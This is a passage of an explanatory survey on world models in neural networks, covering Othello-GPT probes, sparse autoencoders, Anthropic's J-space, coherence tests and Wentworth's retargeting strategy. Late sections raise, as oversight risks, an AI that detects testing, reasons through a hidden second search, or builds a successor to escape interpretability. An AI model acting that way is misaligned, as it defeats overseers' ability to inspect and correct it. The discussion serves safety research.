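The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right for up to 99.6% of squares, whereas linear probes for black and white were right for only about 75%.

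Labelling a disc "black" or "white" gives the same information as labelling it "mine" or "yours" if one knows whose turn it is. Suppose a weighted sum m is +1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". On black's turns the disc is black if m is +1, and on white's turns it is black if m is −1. To find black discs, a probe would have to multiply m by a number that changes sign every turn, which a weighted sum cannot do. "Mine" is more convenient for the network because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a model.

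The simpler representation was also easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding one direction to the activations at each layer, the same operation that later became common for steering language models. They could also erase a disc, or partly undo a disc's last change of colour by subtracting a direction for "flipped".

| Edit to the represented board | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
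|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour with a nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from facts that are easy to guess. For instance, an occupied square never becomes empty again, so the list of moves shows which squares are empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that places every disc correctly but never changes its colour. The linear "mine or yours" probe closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and the highest possible score, so the network has learned how discs change colour as well as where players put them.

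### How unified the board is

Each probe reads one square, so 64 accurate probes do not show that the network represents the board as a whole. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticizes the original experiment on these grounds, retests the hypothesis on seven families of language models with a different method, and presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

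*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for structure that the squares share. Ordinary linear probes need a separate direction for each combination of square and state, 192 in all. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns one vector per square and one per state, and combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When they compressed the linear probes to the same size by a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%.

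The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a square's vector belong to adjacent squares, far more than in two control probes that Lee and colleagues trained without Othello-GPT's activations. Their probe shows that the 192 directions fit together in an orderly way, but they do not claim that the network itself builds the board by combining squares with states.

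The process that produces this board looks much less tidy. Researchers who traced it found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the network has learned only such rules, although they could not exclude that it has also learned a single compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise looks for individual neurons that follow simple rules about the board. It describes the network in the usual way, as first updating the board and then using the board to predict legal moves.

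Nanda and colleagues found that that order often reversed from about move 30, with the network having the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, knowing that a square is empty and what surrounds it may be enough to tell whether a move is legal. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. Someone who read only the board would understand much of the network's behaviour but could miss a decision based on a shortcut.

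A single network can also track the state of more than one game. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of Othello at once. Linear probes could read the board for each variant, though less accurately than in networks trained on a single variant.

A network with a readable board can still give some probability to illegal moves. The 0.01% rate covers only the network's top prediction. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They also cite a study in which a version trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Accurate probes would not reveal this failure of coherence.

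### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Othello is an unusually easy case because researchers knew exactly which board state the network should represent. For less familiar environments, the theorem in *General agents contain world models* gives a way to recover the world model from an agent's choices alone.

Besides full observability, the theorem assumes that the environment's rules don't change and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made up of several steps and has a *failure rate* δ, meaning it achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps it can specify in sequence. The aim is to recover the transition probabilities, such as the chance that a robot vacuum cleaner gets over the edge of a rug when it drives forward.

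Researchers can find this chance by offering the robot a choice. If it first turns left, it must then get over the edge at most k times in 100 attempts; if it first turns right, it must get over more than k times. If the true chance is 80%, a perfect agent turns right for every k up to 79 and left from 80 onwards. Researchers can therefore work out the 80% from the value of k at which the robot switches, even if they see only its first turn.

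A less capable agent makes mistakes, but only when the two options are about equally good. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose an option that is half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the example, it can then choose wrongly only for k between 78 and 81, because outside this range one option is more than twice as likely to succeed as the other. The researchers still learn the chance to within about 2 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points. This roughly tenfold gain in precision from a hundred times as many attempts fits the 1/√n rate in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

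The accuracy of the recovered model depends on how reliable the agent is and how long its goals are. For goals of depth 1, the theorem gives no useful bound, so an agent whose goals cover only the next step may not need a world model at all. Less capable agents need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the assumption that an agent is equally competent at every goal, and gives a separate guarantee for each transition. Each guarantee uses goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. A robot that is excellent in the living room but poor near the stairs would then yield a reliable model of only the living room. This is a problem for safety, because people most need an accurate model of the dangerous situations that an agent has rarely handled.

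The recovered model describes transitions between states, so somebody must already have a way to tell the states apart.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes have a related drawback, because researchers must decide in advance what to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of networks that solve tasks in unexpected ways. Image networks may recognise an elephant by the texture of its hide, or a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. Reading individual neurons doesn't help much, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

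A *sparse autoencoder* tries to find a network's concepts without a list from people. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a *feature*, and each number f gives the strength of that feature for the current input. In a common version, training minimises

(error in reconstructing x) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

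where no f can be negative and λ sets the price of using features. Because every active feature adds to the cost, the autoencoder learns to leave most of them at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to give it a name. If all goes well, one feature might stand for "the diamond is in the vault", although nobody asked for it.

Othello-GPT is a hard test for sparse autoencoders because researchers already know which concepts the network uses. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Huben and others whose autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board. Linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from the same network, so the information was there, but the autoencoders had divided it up differently. An autoencoder's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

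Other sparse autoencoders have been more useful. Cao and colleagues gave Othello-GPT illegal moves and tried to detect them without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they measured the shift in sparse autoencoder features instead, several of the eight kinds they tested did better than the raw activations, and the best reached about 75%. The scores of legal and illegal moves still overlapped considerably.

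Lee and colleagues raise the deeper concern that a sparse autoencoder normally treats its features as an unordered collection, whereas a board consists of discs on squares. The features for "white" and "D3" would not be enough to describe a board unless something also recorded which disc was on which square. A world model needs such relations throughout. For example, the features for "diamond", "robber" and "vault" might all be active whether the robber is leaving the vault with the diamond or without it.

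### Concepts a language model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for concepts that many parts of a language model share. The idea comes from *global workspace theory*, which holds that most processing in the human brain happens in separate specialised systems, and that a small amount of information enters a common workspace that all of them can read from.

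To find such a workspace in the company's Claude models, the researchers used the model's own vocabulary. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final activations, now and later in the text, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

The method that Gurnee and colleagues call the *Jacobian lens* multiplies a list of activations by the matrix J, then applies the model's usual last step for choosing words to give every word a score. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to output at some point. Each word has its own direction in the activations. The *J-space* is the part of the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

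When a prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

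The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but it strongly affects this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each middle step from average activations, much as one might build a probe, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up about 10–15% of the direction, and swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space fixed. A probe can therefore consist mostly of information that has little influence on the model's reasoning.

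To test whether different parts of the model use the same concept, the researchers swapped its internal representation of "France" for that of "China" while it answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to match China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens doesn't capture them well.

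Much of the information the model uses never passes through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. No count appeared in the J-space, and changing the directions for numbers did not affect where the lines ended. When the model was asked for the count, the count did appear there, and the same change altered the answer from 46 to 65.

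The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's whole architecture. Two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory say in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that they discussed the work with Anthropic while it was still changing. Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models.

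### One module or many

The proposal to extract an AI's world model and discard the rest requires the world model to be in one place. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that this will tend to be true of capable AIs. He imagines an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two tasks never overlap, it can keep a separate model for each. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, a heated reply may mean that the opponent is distracted, and the AI will play better if it can use its knowledge of people in its chess. Similarly, a planner that might need any fact for any goal benefits from having all of them accessible. He also cites Stanislas Dehaene's work on the global workspace in the human brain, the theory that later inspired Anthropic's experiments.

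The best-known evidence against a single store of facts is an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but did not carry over to questions about Rome. Researchers made the edit with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that activations for a subject retrieve a new fact. Similarly, a change to a fact about cheese did not carry over to particular cheeses.

Ruthenis expects more capable AIs to have a unified world model, but he also suspects that researchers have partly failed to see one that already exists. The AIs he discusses were far weaker than those Anthropic tested.

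Replacing France with China carried over to answers about the capital, the language and the continent because it changed which country the model was representing. The model then retrieved facts it had already stored about China. The replacement left the stored facts unchanged, whereas ROME edits a stored fact directly. The two results are compatible if a model stores its facts in many places but represents the concepts it uses to retrieve them in a common format.

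A common format would still support Ruthenis's hope of decoding a whole world model at once. The J-space is some evidence for such a format in the middle layers of a language model. But it contains only the few concepts in use at a given moment, not the stored knowledge that connects them. Someone who extracted it from the spider example would find "spider", but not the fact that spiders have eight legs.

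The world model is also not fully separate from the rest of the AI. In Othello-GPT, rules for particular squares help to compute the board, and shortcuts predict moves before the board is computed. In Claude, the count that determines where a line ends is outside the J-space. Developers who kept only the shared concepts would lose abilities like this one. If they kept the whole AI and changed a shared concept instead, its deliberate answers might change while its automatic behaviour stayed the same, as when Claude named a French author but kept writing in Spanish.

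## Testing whether a world model is accurate

A world model can make good predictions and still be wrong about the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Both alignment strategies need a more accurate model than this, because an agent with a new goal or policy will try plans that the old predictions never covered.

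### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next direction in taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and the directions in between, such as "east, north, north". The networks never saw a map. The one the researchers drew has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the effective length of the streets, and a third from random walks.

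All three networks did well on the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and between 96% and 99% of complete routes between new pairs of junctions were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes could also identify the car's current junction from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a street map from the routes. Their algorithm followed real streets wherever it could and added a new street only when a route would not otherwise fit. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would need flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to Manhattan.

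The faulty maps mattered once the car had to leave its planned route. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%.

### Two tests of coherence

Vafa and colleagues' *sequence compression* test checks whether a network allows the same moves after different routes to the same place. Suppose a road runs from west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D. A car starts at A and drives one junction east or west at a time, but cannot go past either end. "East" and "east, east, west" both take it to B, and from there it can go east twice but not west twice. If a network allows "east, east" after the short route but not after the long one, it fails the test, because its predictions don't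 reflect that both routes end at B.

The other test, *sequence distinction*, compares routes to different junctions. "East" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. A further "east, east" is legal from B but not from C, so the network should allow it only after the first route. Checking only the next turn would not reveal whether the network confuses B with C, because the car can go either way from both junctions.

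In the table, the compression score is how often, on average, the network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place. The distinction score looks at continuations that are valid from one place but not another, and gives the share that the network also allowed only from the first place. The last two columns give the share of routes that were valid when random detours replaced 10% or 75% of turns.

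| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks could tell places apart but often failed to recognise a place it had reached by another route, so a tester needs to measure both abilities. It also handled detours best, but the variety of its routes may not be the only reason, because it had 91 million training routes and the shortest-route network had 2.9 million.

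The tests are based on the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, a result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, but it may be very long. In the disc game, two boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up on one of them. A network that never made a mistake about the next move would have the right model, but one that is right 99.9% of the time might not, because its few mistakes could be in the places where the states differ.

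On the same tests, a version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did poorly, though the two looked similar on standard measures. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets.

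Some of this incoherence depends on how developers build and train the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while wider layers made almost no difference. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks that learned to predict several turns at once became better at compression but slightly worse at distinction.

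### Orbits and Newton's law

Few real environments have a finite list of states that a researcher can write down, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues test how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and velocities of a star and its planet determine the force between them. A network that had learned to represent the system by these quantities should need only a few examples to learn to predict that force.

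A network with 109 million parameters, trained on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. After further training on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

Next they trained the network on forces in thousands of other solar systems, and used an automated search to find the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law is

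F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect at all.

A very simple learning method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples. So the examples contained enough information, but the network had not organised what it had learned around those quantities, and its training had never required it to. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks may keep only the distinctions their original task requires. For example, when they trained Othello networks to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves.

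In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them like words in a vocabulary, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representations with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network cannot work out the distance in Newton's law.

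Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. A network given the last 100 positions in effect learned Kepler's description of an orbit, because it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the forces less precisely, at about 0.9. A network given only the last two positions in effect learned Newton's description, encoding the forces at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

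The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so developers who selected for prediction alone would have chosen it. It would be less useful for working out what happens when a new force pushes a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model would generalise to situations very unlike the training data, but did not test this. They found the forces with linear probes, so it remains uncertain whether their network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test. A researcher who looked only for forces might miss the Keplerian network's different model and conclude that it had no coherent model.

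A network that represents the right quantities may not use them to make its forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the motion of pendulums and springs from two images. The baseline predicted the features of each later image in turn. The alternative converted the two images into a position and a velocity, then calculated all later motion from a learned formula for the system's energy. Over 20 seconds, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle was about 51° for the baseline and 13° for the alternative, although the alternative had extra training data on accelerations. Christou and colleagues conclude that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

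### Video and robot world models

Many developers now use video generators as world models. A generated video has no known scale and often no reliable frame rate, so it is hard to tell whether a falling ball has the right acceleration. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this difficulty by putting two objects in the same scene. If two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps, they should reach the bottom together, however the camera was set up. Most of the tests use the score

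S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

where a and b are measurements that should be equal. If one block takes 2 seconds and the other takes 3, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For projectiles and collisions, the score is simply the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

Six leading video generators all scored about 0.8 on a standard measure of visual quality, but their average physics scores were between 0.15 and 0.42. One scored 0.85 on the sliding blocks, but none scored above 0.08 on collisions. The larger version of one model, Wan2.2, scored twice as high overall as the smaller version but did worse on collisions. Some of the low scores may come from objects vanishing or changing shape rather than from violations of physics, because Thozhiyoor and colleagues do not automatically separate the two.

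They also asked four AI models that can interpret video to judge whether a scene obeyed the relevant law. The best was right about two-thirds of the time, and the others did little or no better than guessing. Developers therefore can't yet rely on another model to do this kind of testing. *PhyGround* (2026) instead uses 459 human annotators and scores each of 13 physical laws separately, because an overall score can hide a failure on one of them. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that larger video models generally produce better-looking videos but still break physical laws.

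A robot's world model also has to predict the results of bad actions. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations. They gave each model 1,750 sequences of actions and compared the predicted videos with a physics simulator's output for the same actions. The sequences included expert actions, slightly altered expert actions, actions suited to a different starting position, and movements drawn from everything the robot could feasibly do.

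On the non-expert actions, the error in the path of the robot's hand rose by 2.2 to 4.8 cm in all six models. This figure includes a fixed penalty for visibly broken videos, such as those where the arm blurred or disappeared. Other videos looked plausible, but the arm did not make the commanded movement. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error, in one model from about 7 cm to less than 4 cm. A developer who tested only on expert demonstrations would have missed much of the problem, and a new policy is likely to depart from those demonstrations.

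Developers also run robot policies inside world models to find the best one without wearing out real robots. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies performed better inside both world models tested than in reality, though each policy had only five real trials per task. A model that makes every task somewhat too easy may still rank the policies correctly, but a safety specification requires the actual probability of failure, which such a model would underestimate. The ranking can also be wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five world models, only some of which preserved the real order of three policies when generating frames with very little computation. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which analyses 324,000 simulated trials, describes the properties that make a world model reliable for evaluating policies as still poorly understood.

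### What testing cannot settle

A test set contains only a sample of what could happen. A world model that fails once in every 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests without an error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without an error. The calculation also assumes that the model will face the same mix of situations in use as in testing, which is unlikely if a planner favours plans that exploit the model's errors. Such errors also limit the guarantee in Guaranteed Safe AI, however good the proof is.

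Testers may also leave out the same processes that the model does. In the orbit experiments, Vafa and colleagues did not simulate the planets' pull on each other, because it is tiny compared with the sun's. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a network could match their simulation perfectly without representing an effect that astronomers have to include. Their tests also require someone to specify the correct world model in advance, which is possible for a street map but much harder for an economy.

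If people can measure only observations, they cannot directly test what a model represents about the world that produced them. If the owners of the SmartVault compared a model's predicted videos with the camera's actual footage, a model that correctly predicted a doctored image would pass the test, whether or not it also represented the theft. To check whether it represented the theft, the owners would need independent evidence of where the diamond was.

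### Reasoning outside the readable part

People might test everything they can read in a network and still miss the computation that determines a dangerous action. John Wentworth therefore wants a guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking bypasses the structures that an interpretability method identifies. Suppose researchers find a search process inside a robot vacuum cleaner's network and confirm that its goal is a clean floor. The robot could still pursue a different goal if a second search, in a form their tools don't recognise, could override the first.

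He also requires that the tools keep working when the network's architecture or ontology changes, and that each structure they find correspond robustly to what people mean, not just correlate loosely with it. He warns that people can understand each of 100 parts without understanding the system they form. If understanding the parts were enough, neural networks would already be easy to understand, because a single neuron is very simple.

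Wentworth thinks natural abstractions are well suited to the completeness requirement. If they contain all the information that is relevant at a distance, an AI gains no capability by reasoning in other terms, so its important reasoning should use them. But this argument relies on an unproven version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also covers only which information a capable system needs. Researchers would still have to show that they had found every place where a particular network uses it.

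Existing tools fall well short of covering everything a model represents. A probe covers only the property its designers chose. Anthropic's Jacobian lens misses the count that determines where a line of text ends. Sparse autoencoders are meant to cover all the activations at a layer, but reconstruct them only approximately, and the part they lose could contain important information.

The features they do find are also in some doubt. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, cites experiments in which autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on measures of interpretability and at editing the network's behaviour. If so, a list of features with sensible names is weak evidence that researchers have found the network's own concepts, and even weaker evidence that they have found all of them. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, which sells an alternative to these methods,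 and so has an interest in the conclusion.

His company's model, Steerling-8B, comes closer to completeness at one point in the network. The score for each word there is an exact sum of parts, so anything that affects the choice of word appears in at least one of them. But one part, the residual, is unreadable. Even a small residual could matter, because a signal for whether the system is being tested takes up only one bit and would barely change the residual's average contribution.

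A world model written in code meets the requirement for its own predictions, because all the computation is in the program. However, the agent that uses the program may be a neural network with its own world model. If a language model plans a robot's route using a readable simulator, people can check the simulator, but the language model may also draw on knowledge that the simulator doesn't contain. Guaranteed Safe AI avoids this problem because it checks the proposed plan, not the reasoning behind it.

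So no current method provides what Wentworth asks for in a trained network. A participant in the same discussion points out that even a complete reading of one network might not be enough, because an AI could persuade a more capable system to act for it or build a successor that does most of the thinking.

### Evidence for written, coded and extracted models

The same test result can justify different amounts of confidence, depending on where a model came from.

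| | Written by people | Learned as code | Extracted from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect | All the equations and assumptions | All the rules, although thousands of them may interact | The parts that the method covers |
| Main evidence of accuracy | Established science and new measurements | Recorded events, and trials in altered environments | Predictions, coherence tests and performance on new tasks |
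| Main reason for doubt | Processes that the writers left out or approximated badly | Rules that fit the recorded events by accident, or objects that the detector mislabelled | Both of these problems, and computation outside the extracted part |

When experts write a model, much of the evidence for it exists before anyone tests it. Newton's law has agreed with a vast range of measurements, so a simulator that uses it needs fewer tests of gravity than a network trained only on orbits. Testers can concentrate on the assumptions specific to the simulator, such as ignoring the pull between planets. They can also derive consequences that nobody has observed and check those.

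A program that a system learns from data has no such history. If the system kept revising the program until it reproduced every recorded event, that match is weak evidence that the program is accurate. PoE-World's success in rearranged video-game levels is better evidence, because it had not learned from those levels. People can also read a learned rule and notice that it makes no sense. For example, a reader could reject the formula F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) as a law of gravity without running another test.

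A simple method led to Newton's law in the orbit experiments because Vafa and colleagues supplied the masses, positions and velocities. This suggests a compromise in which people choose the variables and a system learns the rules that connect them. But someone modeling a burglary or a disease would first have to find the right variables.

People who extract a world model from a network have to check both that it is true of the world and that it matches what the network uses. The tangled map of Manhattan may fairly represent how the taxi network behaves, but it is a bad map of the city. A very flexible probe, on the other hand, might produce a correct map that the network never uses. Developers who plan to discard the network and train a new policy on the extracted model mainly need the model to be accurate, while those who want to keep the network and change its goal must have a model that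 matches what the network uses.

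## Making a learned concept the AI's goal

A trained agent may have a detailed concept of human flourishing that plays no part in its choices. To re-aim the agent, developers have to find that concept and connect it to whatever selects the agent's actions. John Wentworth would replace the goal of a search process inside the network, and Steven Byrnes would edit the value function. Both plans are for AIs that don't exist yet, so the case for and against them is mostly argument, with a few experiments on small networks.

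### Retargeting a search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) sets out a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which makes it likely that the AI has concepts close to human ones. It also relies on the assumption that a capable AI plans with a *retargetable search*, a general process that takes a goal as input and looks for a way to achieve it. If a robot vacuum cleaner uses such a process to find routes to its charger, changing the input from the charger to the kitchen will make it find routes to the kitchen.

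Developers would then identify the AI's internal concept for the target they want, such as human values, corrigibility or the user's intention. Next they would identify the search process and rewire it, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the target.

Alignment researchers often separate *outer alignment*, choosing a good goal, from *inner alignment*, making the AI pursue that goal instead of another it learned in training. Wentworth claims that his strategy completely removes the inner problem because developers set the goal directly, though they still have to choose a good one.

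Developers could instead reward good behaviour and fix problems as they appear. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth recalls giving this roughly a 10% chance of working. He expects the AI to learn the right concepts, but he doesn't expect rewards to select them as its goal. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so a concept of what raters will approve of predicts the rewards better than a concept of what they want. ELK's human simulator has the same advantage over the direct translator. Developers who edit the goal by hand have to identify the right concept themselves instead of relying on rewards to select it.

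Wentworth concedes several problems. The AI may have no single concept for the target, in which case developers would have to build the target from concepts the AI does have. They would also need experiments to learn which targets are easy to express in those concepts. He guesses that "user intention" and "human mimicry" are more promising than "human values". Developers would probably have to repeat the edit throughout training, even while the search is only partly formed, so that the AI doesn't become misaligned first.

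He also doesn't consider the strategy robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. But he wants the AI to be competent enough to handle ontology shifts, since they might otherwise corrupt the target. Developers would therefore need an AI capable enough to preserve the concept but weak enough that people would survive an error in choosing it, and nobody has shown that such a level of capability exists.

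If either assumption fails, the strategy fails. Wentworth replies that many alignment proposals more complicated than this one would also suffer, since interpretability may depend on natural abstractions. He adds that an AI without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search.

### How exact the target must be

A target can be slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in a few places, and Wentworth argues that only the latter is a serious problem. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and V(x) the score the AI gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses x*, the outcome with the highest score, and the best outcome is x₀, then

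U(x*) ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ V(x₀) − ε ≥ U(x₀) − 2ε

On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of at most 0.05 in the score would cost people at most 0.1.

The guarantee no longer holds if the error is large anywhere the AI can reach. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the number of nails, it produced thumbtacks that were useless as nails, and when they judged it by weight, it produced big useless chunks of metal. Both measures had been reasonable for an ordinary factory. Two concepts that match in 999 out of 1,000 situations also fail the condition, because they may differ completely in the remaining one.

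Wentworth thinks some concepts do have definitions that hold up under this kind of pressure. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they only ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the secrets, an adversary may still extract the secrets with more complicated statistics. But if the signal and the secrets have zero *mutual information*, observing the signal doesn't reduce uncertainty about the secrets, so no analysis of the signal can recover anything about them. Wentworth wants similarly robust definitions for alignment targets, but he doesn't have one for human values.

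### Wentworth's plan and the supposed fallback

Retargeting is the last step of the plan Wentworth describes as his median happy trajectory. First, researchers would have to understand agency and abstraction well enough to build interpretability tools that generalise. They currently tend to pick a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron, a direction in the activations, or the kind of weight component that ROME edits, and treat it as the network's unit of meaning. These units often mix several meanings, which Wentworth takes as a sign that researchers have imposed their own categories on the network instead of discovering the ones it uses.

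He hopes for a theorem that can be used to predict which structures inside a trained system will correspond to which structures in its surroundings. It would have to cover human brains as well as networks, because a translation also needs an accurate account of what people mean by their concepts. He would prefer a mathematical account, since people can misread ordinary language.

Wentworth's 2023 plan and 2025 update both present retargeting as the main strategy, and neither sets out to build an exact model of the world. One forum commenter described the plan as an attempt to build exact, physics-based world models, with steerable learned models as a fallback, but Seth Herd replied that he wasn't sure Wentworth calls for a physics simulation. Dalrymple wants an exact simulator, but Wentworth uses physical simulations, such as one of a rigid object made of connected particles, only to test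 his theory of abstraction.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth expects the same theory to provide much better interpretability even if trained systems turn out not to tend to develop general-purpose search. If he thought only 18 to 24 months remained, he would build whatever he could with the best understanding available.

### Whether capable AIs search

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, considers retargeting a useful baseline but raised two objections in the comments on Wentworth's proposal. One is that retargeting can't use the weak evidence that imperfect interpretability tools provide, because developers must locate both the concept and the search before they can change anything. In a *debate*, by contrast, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and each could use even crude interpretability to point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth agrees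 that this objection is a crux of the disagreement.

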